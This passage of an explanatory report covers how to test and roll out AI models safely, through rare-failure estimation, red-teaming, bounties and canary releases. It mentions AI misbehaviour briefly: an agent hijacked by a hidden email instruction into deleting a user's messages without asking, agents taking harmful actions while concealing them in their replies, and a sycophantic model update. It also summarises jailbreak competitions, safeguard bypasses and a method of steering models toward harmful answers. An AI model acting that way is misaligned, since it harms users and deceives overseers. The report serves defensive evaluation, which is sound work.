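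Enrichment doesn't remove the bias that false alarms cause. Suppose an automated grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. It will flag about five of the 5,000 ordinary ones, and after weighting, those five will add roughly 10 in 10,000 to the estimated rate, when the true rate is 1.1 in 10,000. People should check the flagged conversations by hand, which is feasible with so few.

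### If risky use grows after launch

The weights are correct only if p(x) describes traffic at full release. If risky contexts grow from 1 percent of traffic to 5 percent, the failure rate rises to 5.1 in 10,000, more than four times the forecast. The forecast is then off by more than eight standard errors, because the standard error accounts only for random sampling variation.

It is therefore better to report the rate within each stratum and then show the overall rate for a range of shares:

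| Share of traffic in risky contexts | Failures per 10,000 conversations | Failures a day, in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 600 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1,100 |
| 2% | 2.1 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 5.1 | 5,100 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 10,100 |

Anyone who doubts the developer's traffic forecast can pick another row. After launch, a classifier can count risky conversations in live traffic within a day, so the developer can see which row applies long before reviewers have found enough failures to notice a change in the failure rate. The table assumes that the rates within each stratum stay the same. If the people who arrive later are in worse trouble than those in the stage, the failure rate in even the right row will be too low.

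### Searching for rare outputs

Importance sampling can also measure failures too rare to find with any practical amount of random testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on small language models with one, two and four layers. The methods tested had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when given random inputs of a certain type, such as strings of Python code. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, with which random sampling would usually miss the token entirely.

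The two importance samplers oversampled inputs that push the model towards the target token, then corrected their estimates for the oversampling. One adjusted each position in the input separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, using a technique from automated jailbreaking (finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training). Both beat two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. The random walk was the better of the two samplers on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

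These methods fail when the search finds no input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, although that output's probability is easy to calculate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that the importance samplers' estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. An estimate of zero is the most dangerous error here because it suggests that the behaviour won't occur. One of the extrapolation methods tended to overestimate instead, which Parulekar and Liu suggest might suit a cautious audit of catastrophic risks. They also object that the original study adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't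 have.

Wu and Hilton looked for rare inputs, but an ordinary input can also produce a rare harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely answer to each, but 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request.

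To estimate these small probabilities more cheaply, they built an unsafe version of each model:

1. Compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and take the average difference.
2. Add some of this difference to the model's activity while it writes, which makes harmful answers much more likely.
3. Blend the result with the original model, or switch back to the original after the first part of the answer, so that the two don't drift too far apart.
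4. Sample answers from this unsafe version, and have an automated judge mark the harmful ones.
5. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and take the average over all answers.

The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The brute-force figures came from 10,000 samples per request, so they are also imprecise for probabilities that low.

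*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports less impressive results from the same method. With 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimates missed the reference values by 31 percent for disinformation, 44 percent for hate and harassment, and 129 percent for illegal goods. The researchers were comparing it with their own method, which missed by 14 to 26 percent. Even an error of 129 percent would be tolerable for many release decisions, because the developer mainly needs to know whether a failure will happen ten times a day or ten thousand.

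The wording of a request matters far more than errors of that size. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance, approximately, of answering harmfully, but for one rewording the chance was 28 percent. Requests on the same subject can therefore differ in risk by a factor of millions even within one stratum, so a developer should sample many phrasings instead of testing one phrasing many times.

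In a staged rollout, a developer could apply the method to the prompts that users actually sent and learn how close each harmless reply came to being harmful. That would supply better scores for the extreme-value forecasts described earlier. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outside evaluators don't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering, so it remains untested on long conversations and work by agents.

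### Finding an effect and knowing how far it extends

Medical researchers use enrichment mostly to find out whether a drug works at all. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines enrichment as choosing patients in whom a drug's effect, if there is one, will be easier to detect. One way is to choose patients at high risk. In a trial of the heart drug enalapril, 44 percent of the very ill patients on placebo died within six months, and 253 patients were enough to show that the drug saved lives. Trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 patients.

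Oversampling risky users can also help rule out harm. The FDA recommends including patients at relatively high risk of heart disease in safety studies of new diabetes drugs, because a trial of feasible size can then rule out a given increase in risk. A developer could compare two versions of a chatbot on conversations with people in crisis. If the new version failed in 1 percent of these conversations and the old one in 2 percent, this would be good evidence that the new version was safer for such people, and the developer would not need to weight the results.

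The enriched sample wouldn't show how often the new version fails among the public. In the invented example, its raw failure rate is about 50 in 10,000, some 45 times the true rate. It also wouldn't show that the new version halves failures outside the sample. The FDA expects a drug to reduce risk by about the same proportion in high-risk and low-risk patients, but enalapril's proportional benefit was larger in sicker patients.

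Enrichment can also mean choosing patients who are especially likely to respond to a drug, usually because they have some biological marker. The guidance warns that a trial of only such patients overstates how well the drug would work in everyone and provides no direct information about patients without the marker. It encourages companies to include some patients without the marker in most trials, and more of them the less certain it is that the marker predicts who will respond. Labels should also mention the groups that nobody studied. The FDA will still approve a drug based on an enriched trial, but normally only for patients like those in the trial. A chatbot developer can't rely on anything like a prescription to limit use to the kinds of people it studied.

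### Risks nobody thought of

A developer can oversample only the risks it has thought of. Liu and colleagues tested how much this can matter by using Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small model wrote toxic stories. The estimate was within about 3 percent of the reference value. When they widened the definition of "toxic" and reused the same samples, the new estimate was 58 percent too low, because the unsafe version of the model used for sampling had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. Liu and colleagues' own method, which samples only from the original model, stayed within about 2 percent in its better configurations.

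The usual reply is to keep part of every sample random. Pinterest similarly adds a small constant to every risk score, so that any item has some chance of selection. That keeps the estimate right on average, but reviewers will hardly ever see an unexpected problem if its chance of selection is tiny. The random part has to be large enough to find such problems. In the invented example, the 5,000 ordinary conversations are a random sample of everything the developer considered safe. If an unforeseen failure occurs there once in 2,000 conversations, the sample has a 92 percent chance of including at least one case. If it occurs once in 50,000, the chance is only 10 percent.

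Red-teamers can find some of these rarer failures, but nobody knows how often the public will send the prompts they invent, so their results have no weights and can't be included in the estimate. Reviewers can use a checklist of the failures the developer is counting when they read the enriched part, but in the random part they should note anything that looks wrong, because the checklist would lead them to miss new kinds of failure. If they find a new kind, the developer can make it a separate stratum in the next stage and oversample it there.

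## What does red-teaming add to a pilot?

Few people who join a pilot try to break the product, so its defences can go almost untested even in a large pilot. In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company asked for trusted testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups, and advised them to start with websites they trusted.

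The main danger was prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or document to trick an AI agent into acting against its user. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude read an email that posed as a request from an employer and deleted the user's messages without asking. Such attackers aren't users of the product, so inviting another 10,000 subscribers would add only possible victims, and the developer has to recruit attackers separately.

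### Why reweighting fails for attackers

Attackers change their approach when a developer improves its defences, so the developer can't treat them as one more stratum by measuring how often red-teamers succeed and weighting the result by the expected share of attacks at full release. That method works for people who ask about medication, because they don't change their questions when the developer improves the answers. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes real adversaries as continually seeking new attacks and tailoring them to particular targets and defences.

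Attackers also share what works, so a technique that one person spent thirty hours finding may take the next a minute to copy. In the first worked example, 2 percent of conversations at full release were attempts at misuse, and the total failure rate was 14.4 per 100,000. If a technique that works half the time spreads to everyone attempting misuse, the total rises to about 1,004 per 100,000, although the product and the number of attackers are the same. This is a form of interference, because one attacker's discovery changes the success rate of the others.

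Attackers can also wait for the full release. Suppose that hijacking a browser agent earns a thief $5 per victim, and that finding a way to do it costs $20,000 in time. A pilot with 1,000 users offers at most $5,000, so the attack isn't worth developing, but a release to a million users offers up to $5 million. A thief who happened to find the technique during the pilot would do better to save it for the release, because using it early would give the developer a chance to block it.

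### Existence, effort and prevalence

Red-teaming can show that a failure exists and how much skill, time and money it took to cause it, but not how often it will occur among the public. That depends on how many people attack, how hard they try and what they learn from each other.

A single reproducible break is enough to show that a model can produce a harmful output. Kaur (2026) expresses this as odds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the procedure for confirming breaks has a 1 percent false positive rate, one confirmed break multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce the harmful output. Finding no break hardly changes those odds when the failure is rare.

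A failed attack is better evidence about effort, but only if the same attackers would probably have broken a weaker system. Let q₁ be the chance that they break a weak system and q₀ the chance that they break a strong one. When they fail, the odds that the system is weak are multiplied by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In Kaur's illustrative figures, if attackers break 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of strong ones, their failure to break a system cuts the odds that it is weak to a ninth. If they break 85 percent of strong systems instead, their failure cuts the odds by only a third. A developer can estimate q₁, the rate at which attackers break weak systems, by having the same people attack a version with known weaknesses.

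The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is its attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Because this rate is a percentage, readers can mistake it for a measure of how common failures are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rate means little without a threat model that specifies what the attackers want, what they are allowed to do and what counts as success. Comparing rates from different threat models often doesn't show which system is safer.

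### One browser agent and its changing tests

Anthropic published attack success rates with each major expansion of its browser agent. For the pilot, it ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude acting without asking for approval at each step. New safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate", and Anthropic wanted the figure much closer to zero before general release.

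In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, citing results from a new test. An automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Among attacks that reached the model, 10.7 percent succeeded against the original pilot configuration and 1.4 percent against the newer Opus 4.5 model with improved safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* show that the extension expanded to all paid plans on 18 December, still as a beta.

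By the general release in August 2026, none of the attacks in the original test succeeded against the newest models, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a replacement that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 test cases | Pilot version, new safeguards | 11.2% |
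| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026, professional red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| August 2026, professional red-teamers' attacks | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, current safeguards | 0% |
| August 2026, professional red-teamers' attacks | Fable 5, current safeguards | 0.3% |

Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards appears twice, and attacks succeeded about twelve times as often in the later test. For that test, Anthropic let the model reason at length and changed how it graded the results. The new grading produced fewer false positives, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. Stronger attacks are the likelier explanation. The 1.4 percent success rate that supported the wider release in November was therefore for one automated attacker, and a skilled person could have done much better.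 Anthropic warned at the time that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, and that even a 1 percent success rate was a meaningful risk.

The newest models' results are much better, and Anthropic says all the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios. But the published tests cover only instructions hidden in content that Claude reads. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that malicious browser extensions could manipulate several companies' agents, including Claude in Chrome.

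### An invited test and a public one

Anthropic has also tested the filters that stop Claude from helping people make weapons, in two rounds described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In the first, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, although Anthropic offered a reward of up to $15,000.

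The second round was a public demonstration in February 2025. In it, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the system. The filters held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Experts did not break the filters in the first round and the public later did, but the two rounds tested different systems. The experts attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, while the public attacked an updated version and faced different questions. The two results are also statistically compatible. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a break are consistent with a rate of one break per 1,000 hours, and at that rate we would expect almost four breaks in the public round's 3,700 hours.

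*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on later versions. An attack counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the previous generation of filters, but only one in about 198,000 attempts on the new production system, after a total of 1,736 hours. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the new system were as easy to break as the old one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time.

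The results also depended on who was attacking. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the filters, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that looked only at the bounty would have overestimated the effort needed to find one.

### Two public competitions

In the largest of these exercises, a competition in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for prizes totalling $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against each of the 22 models tested. The organisers then reran some of the best attacks. Models broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios after one attack attempt per scenario, and most broke them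 in nearly all scenarios after ten.

In a later competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 8,648 successful attacks by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

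The success rate depends on whether the organisers count attempts or submissions. Participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and the 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as estimates of how often agents are hijacked in real-world use.

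A few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. Four of the templates each came from a single person, and the most successful worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A red team without those four people would have made the models look safer. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked against the other competition models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model, so an attacker may target a new product with techniques developed on someone else's.

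### Red-teaming within a stage

A developer could organise red-teaming alongside a pilot as follows:

1. Define a break in advance, including how serious it must be and how reliably it must work.
2. Recruit attackers with varied skills, such as security researchers, subject specialists, speakers of several languages and amateurs.
3. Give them the same product and safeguards that pilot users have.
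4. Label their traffic and keep it out of prevalence estimates.
5. Fix the budget of time and prize money, and record everyone's hours, including those of people who fail.
6. After each repair, rerun the known attacks and give attackers fresh time to find new ones.
7. Widen access only if the effort needed for a break stays above a level set before testing began.

The definition of failure matters because developers and researchers often disagree about it. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80 percent of the time. Anthropic responded that the behaviour was as designed. If a stage has no agreed definition, its organisers can argue afterwards over whether such a result should stop the rollout.

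Labelling red-team conversations prevents a large error in the estimated failure rate. Suppose pilot users have 500,000 conversations with 50 failures, and red-teamers have another 10,000 with 300 failures. The pilot users' failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but the combined rate is almost seven times as high, and reweighting can't correct it without labels. The model shouldn't see the labels, since it may behave differently if it recognises a test.

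The hours of people who fail matter because the successful attackers' times alone make a break look too easy. Suppose 20 people have 40 hours each and three succeed, after 12, 25 and 33 hours. Those three took 23 hours on average, but the whole group spent 750 hours, or 250 per break. The developer should report both figures, the first to indicate what a talented attacker might need and the second to help predict how many breaks a larger group will find. Separate results for specialists and amateurs would be better still, because a crowd of amateurs can add thousands of hours with little chance of success.

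Retesting has to include new attacks because a repair may block one technique and leave similar ones working. It should also measure how often the safeguards now refuse harmless requests. A filter that blocks every question about chemistry would pass any red-team test on chemical weapons, but the developer would soon have to relax it, and the test results would no longer apply to the product people use.

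To show with 95 percent confidence that breaking the system takes at least 2,000 hours on average, red-teamers need to try for about 6,000 hours without success. If they stop after 2,000 hours without success, they can say with the same confidence only that breaking it takes at least about 670 hours on average.

### From a clean pilot to full release

Suppose a product passes such a test and its true average is one break per 5,000 skilled hours. If breaks occur at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in H skilled hours is 1 − e^(−H/5,000).

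| Period | Attackers' total hours | Expected breaks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 20 red-teamers for 100 hours each | 2,000 | 0.4 | 33% |
| First week of release, 1,000 attackers for 5 hours each | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| First four weeks of release | 20,000 | 4 | 98% |

Nobody would probably break the product during the pilot, but somebody probably would in the first week after release. The product would be equally hard to break in both periods, but after release more people would be trying and they would have more time. Higher rewards would attract more attackers, keep them working for longer and pay for better tools.

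A constant rate is only an approximation, because red-teamers may find the easiest breaks during the pilot and take longer to find later ones. But in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign of leveling off. Many of those successes reused earlier strategies, so the result is better evidence about continued attacks than about new discoveries.

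Extending the pilot can't close this gap. For a 90 percent chance that nobody breaks the product in the first four weeks, breaking it would have to take about 190,000 person-hours on average. Showing that would require about 570,000 person-hours in which nobody succeeds, or a year's full-time work for roughly 285 people. Willison (2026) makes the same point about a public challenge, where 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail.

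### Bounties and live monitoring

Developers can reply that red-teaming can continue after release. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report breaks in the safeguards, keep attackers working on the real product, and live monitoring can catch some of the attackers who don't report. The developer then has to claim only that it will find and repair breaks before they do much harm, rather than that nobody will break the safeguards.

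Anthropic's public demonstration gave attackers two advantages that they would lack in normal operation. An automated grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, which a real criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could normally investigate users who repeatedly set them off and update the filters. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (May 2025), Anthropic announced a new invitation-only bounty programme for Claude Opus 4 and asked for reports of universal jailbreaks seen on social media and other public platforms.

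According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its strongest safeguards so far. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed those safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July after training a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

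Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. As the reply predicts, outsiders found a gap that the tests before launch had missed, and the developer repaired it. But the model was offline for more than two weeks in the meantime, so the episode doesn't show how much harm attackers could do while a product stays available. The outsiders were also researchers at a partner company, not criminals with a reason to hide the gap.

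A bounty has to compete with what an attacker could earn by exploiting the flaw. A $20,000 prize will attract many researchers, but it won't persuade a thief who expects to make $5 million. Monitoring also misses some attacks, because victims have nothing to report when an attack leaves no trace in the agent's reply.

A developer can measure part of its ability to respond during the pilot. Some red-teamers could attack without warning the staff who monitor the system, and the developer could record how many attacks the staff notice, how soon they notice them, and how long each repair takes. Suppose the staff take two days on average to notice a new technique and five more to block it. If each technique hijacks 1,000 users a day at full release, each break harms about 7,000 people, and the four breaks expected in the first four weeks harm about 28,000. The developer can then decide whether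 that is acceptable or it has to respond faster.

This calculation is useful for harms that can be limited or reversed, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank can refund, but much less useful if the first successful attack does permanent damage. Willison thinks current models are much harder to hijack than earlier ones, but still advises against deploying them where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

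## How should a canary release be monitored and rolled back?

The harm a fault does depends partly on how long the developer takes to notice and fix it. A canary release can shorten that time, because the old and new versions run side by side and users can go back to the old one. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Deploy to a production environment*, part of an Australian government standard, requires agencies to phase in AI systems and suggests splitting traffic between versions.

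A typical canary release works as follows:

1. Software randomly assigns a small share of users, say 1 percent, to the new version.
2. A control group uses the old version over the same period.
3. Monitoring software compares the two groups on measures that the developer chose in advance.
4. If the new version does no worse, the developer widens its share in steps, for example to 5, 20, 50 and then 100 percent.
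5. If a rollback trigger fires, everyone returns to the old version.

Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, even in characteristics that the developer can't see.

The canary and the current version have to run at the same time because traffic changes. If a new version replaces the old one in the first week of September and wrong answers to homework questions double, the cause may be the new version or the start of term. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls such before-and-after comparisons risky.

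Monitoring also has to measure each version separately. In Google's example, a new version fails 20 percent of requests but receives only 5 percent of traffic, so it raises the overall failure rate by just 1 percentage point, which is barely visible on a graph of all traffic. Google advises running one canary at a time so that the effects of different canaries don't mix. It also warns that a bad canary can harm the control group, for example by overloading a shared database, which would slow both versions and hide the difference between them.

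AI models are harder to monitor than most software. Burns (2025) points out in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* that it is rarely clear whether a release is working or broken. A new model may answer some questions better and others worse, so the developer has to compare failure rates over many conversations.

### Assigning users instead of conversations

Some effects build up over several conversations, and a canary can detect them only if each user stays on one version. If a 1 percent canary assigned each conversation separately, someone who has 100 conversations a month would have about one with the new version, so nobody would use that version long enough to become dependent on it.

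The monitoring software could also attribute harm to the wrong version. If the new version persuades someone on Monday to stop taking a medicine, and that person describes withdrawal symptoms to the old version on Thursday, the software would count the Thursday conversation against the old version.

The assignment should therefore last for the whole release. As the canary widens, the developer should also report results for the first users separately, because they will have used the new version longest. These steps don't prevent interference between users.

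### How many conversations a comparison needs

Let p₀ be the old version's failure rate and p₁ the new version's. The number of independent observations needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the formula gives

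n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The table shows how long a 1 percent canary would take to collect enough conversations in a product that handles 100 million a day.

| Change in failure rate | Observations per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 3 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 34 minutes |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 2.4 million | 2.4 days |
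| 0.01% to 0.011% | 16.5 million | 16 days |

A product with a hundredth of the traffic would need more than three weeks, instead of 5.6 hours, to detect a doubling from 0.01 percent. Using a very large control group reduces the traffic the canary needs by only about a third in these examples of doubling.

Conversations with the same user aren't fully independent. If each user has m conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many conversations as it would if they were independent. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises from 235,000 to 658,000.

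### Repeated checks and false alarms

The 5 percent chance of a false alarm applies only if the developer tests once. Checking every hour and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance. With five evenly spaced checks, it is about 14 percent.

Repeatedly checking a canary with an ordinary statistical test can produce many false alarms. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) ran 100 simulations in which the two versions were identical, testing after every new pair of observations up to 5,000. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the runs, while the sequential test they had developed for Netflix raised none.

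A sequential test allows for every check in advance. Lindon and colleagues estimate the distribution of a measure in each group, with a band of uncertainty around it, and raise the alarm when the two bands separate at any point. For n observations and an error probability α, an ordinary band extends this far on either side of the estimate:

√[ln(2/α) / 2n]

It is reliable at one sample size chosen beforehand. For a band that remains reliable however often the developer looks, they use

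0.85 × √{[ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] / n}

where e is the base of natural logarithms. With 10,000 observations and α = 0.05, the ordinary band extends 1.4 percentage points and the sequential one 2.8. The developer therefore needs about four times as many observations for the same precision, but can stop as soon as a large fault becomes clear. The test can also end with an all-clear once it rules out any difference larger than a tolerance set by the developer.

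In one Netflix canary, the method detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several devices. Netflix's previous tests would have taken 30 minutes or longer. A follow-up, *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), shortened canary tests further by adjusting for known differences between users.

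Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions because averages can hide serious faults. Two versions may start videos equally quickly on average while one makes a few people wait far longer. Similarly, a chatbot's average rating could rise while its worst answers become more dangerous.

However, this very general test is a poor choice for rare failures. Its formula implies that it would need more than 30 million observations per group to have a 50 percent chance of detecting an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. A sequential test designed for rates is a better choice. The simplest approach is to set the number of checks in advance and divide the 5 percent false-alarm limit equally among them. With 14 daily checks, each gets a limit of 0.36 percent, and reaching 80 percent power at the last check takes about 80 percent more observations than a single test would. More refined methods need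 fewer observations.

Testing many measures causes the same problem. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen, but 12 independent measures, each tested at the 5 percent level, have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Engineers who receive too many false alarms may start ignoring real ones.

### How quickly to widen

A fixed schedule does not adjust to what the developer learns during the rollout. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead proposes setting a budget for the total harm a rollout may cause and a maximum chance of exceeding it. After each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget remains, then chooses the largest next group that keeps the chance of using up the rest within that stage's limit. For a ten-stage release with an overall limit of 5 percent, the limit for each stage could be 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5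 percent.

A simplified example shows how the group can grow. Suppose the budget is 300 extra failures:

1. The first stage has 100,000 conversations, and the results are consistent with up to one extra failure per 10,000. The stage may therefore have caused 10 extra failures.
2. That leaves 290, which at the same rate is enough for 2.9 million conversations.
3. After those, the results are consistent with at most 0.2 extra failures per 10,000, or 60 in the 3 million conversations so far.
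4. The remaining 240 are enough for another 12 million conversations.

In most of Li and colleagues' simulations, the release exceeded its budget about 1.2 percent of the time, below the 5 percent allowed. But the method failed to control the risk when the new version got steadily worse from stage to stage, because it assumes that earlier results are a fair guide to the next stage. A chatbot whose harm builds up with use could break this assumption. The method also assumes that giving one user the new version does not affect other users.

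A single budget works for failures that the developer can reasonably add together, such as wrong answers of similar severity, but not for failures as different as a leaked medical record and a rude reply.

### A complete trigger

A statement such as "we will roll back if quality declines" leaves room for argument when somebody wants to continue. A complete trigger specifies a measure, a threshold, a time window, a person or program that decides, and an action. The following examples are invented:

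| Measure | Threshold | Time window | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical answers per conversation, compared with control | Sequential test shows an increase | Hourly checks for 14 days | Software | Return all canary users to the old version |
| One user's data shown to another | One credible case | Any time | Engineer on duty, within 15 minutes | Stop the new version and secure the data |
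| Users reporting the same serious problem | Five per 100,000 canary users and twice the control rate | 24 hours | Safety lead, within 4 hours | Stop widening; roll back if reviewers confirm it |
| Doubts from expert testers | Two testers independently describe the same change | Before each step | Reviewer outside the product team | Stop widening until a test for the change passes |
| Conversations reaching the grader | Below 95% of the expected number | One hour | Software | Stop widening and repair the monitoring |

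Each trigger also needs a default action in case nobody responds. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a set deadline. A canary release could similarly return to the old version by default.

User reports can reveal problems that no metric covers. Users of the old version complain too, so it helps to compare reports from the two groups. But people who can tell they have the new version may look for faults and report more of them.

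Expert testers can notice a change before anyone has written a test for it. A vague doubt is weak grounds for an immediate rollback, but it is enough to delay the next step while somebody investigates. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call". A rule that paused the rollout when testers had doubts would at least have forced the company to find out what was troubling them.

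### Delayed harms, graders and privacy

Some harm appears only after the canary has widened. Suppose a new version of the product with 100 million daily conversations gives bad advice in one extra conversation per 10,000, and the harm takes 30 days to become visible. If the developer keeps the canary at 1 percent for a week and then releases the new version to everyone, it will have caused about 231,000 extra failures by day 30, compared with 3,000 if the canary had stayed at 1 percent throughout.

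The developer can often detect the problem earlier by counting instances of bad advice instead of waiting for injuries. If it can't recognise the advice as bad, it has to wait longer or accept the risk. It could also keep a small random group on the old version for several months after release to compare later effects, though most users would have been exposed by then.

Errors by automated graders make increases in rare failures harder to detect. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. If the true failure rate doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, the share of conversations flagged rises only from 0.108 to 0.116 percent. Detecting that increase takes about 2.75 million conversations per group, almost 12 times as many as with a perfect grader.

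If people check the flagged conversations by hand, as with an enriched sample, about 294,000 conversations per group are enough, and reviewers have to read only about 660 in total. The reviewers shouldn't know which version produced each answer. A grader can also treat the versions differently, for instance by flagging the new version more often because its answers are longer. The developer should therefore also have people check some unflagged conversations from both groups.

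Privacy rules limit monitoring, as they did when Anthropic investigated its infrastructure faults. A developer can still count crashes, cancelled tasks and complaints without reading conversations. If it needs to read some conversations, it can ask users in both groups for permission in the same way. The comparison should then be fair among those who agree, as long as the version doesn't affect who agrees, but it may not hold for people who refuse. Attaching the version number to every complaint takes little effort and gives investigators a place to start.

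### Harm before rollback

The expected number of extra failures before everyone returns to the old version is

traffic on the new version × excess failure rate × (detection time + rollback time)

The excess failure rate is the new version's rate minus the old one's. Detection time here includes the time people take to decide what to do. In a product with 100 million conversations a day and one extra failure per 10,000, three days would cost

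- 1 million × 1/10,000 × 3 = 300 failures in a 1 percent canary
- 100 million × 1/10,000 × 3 = 30,000 failures at full release

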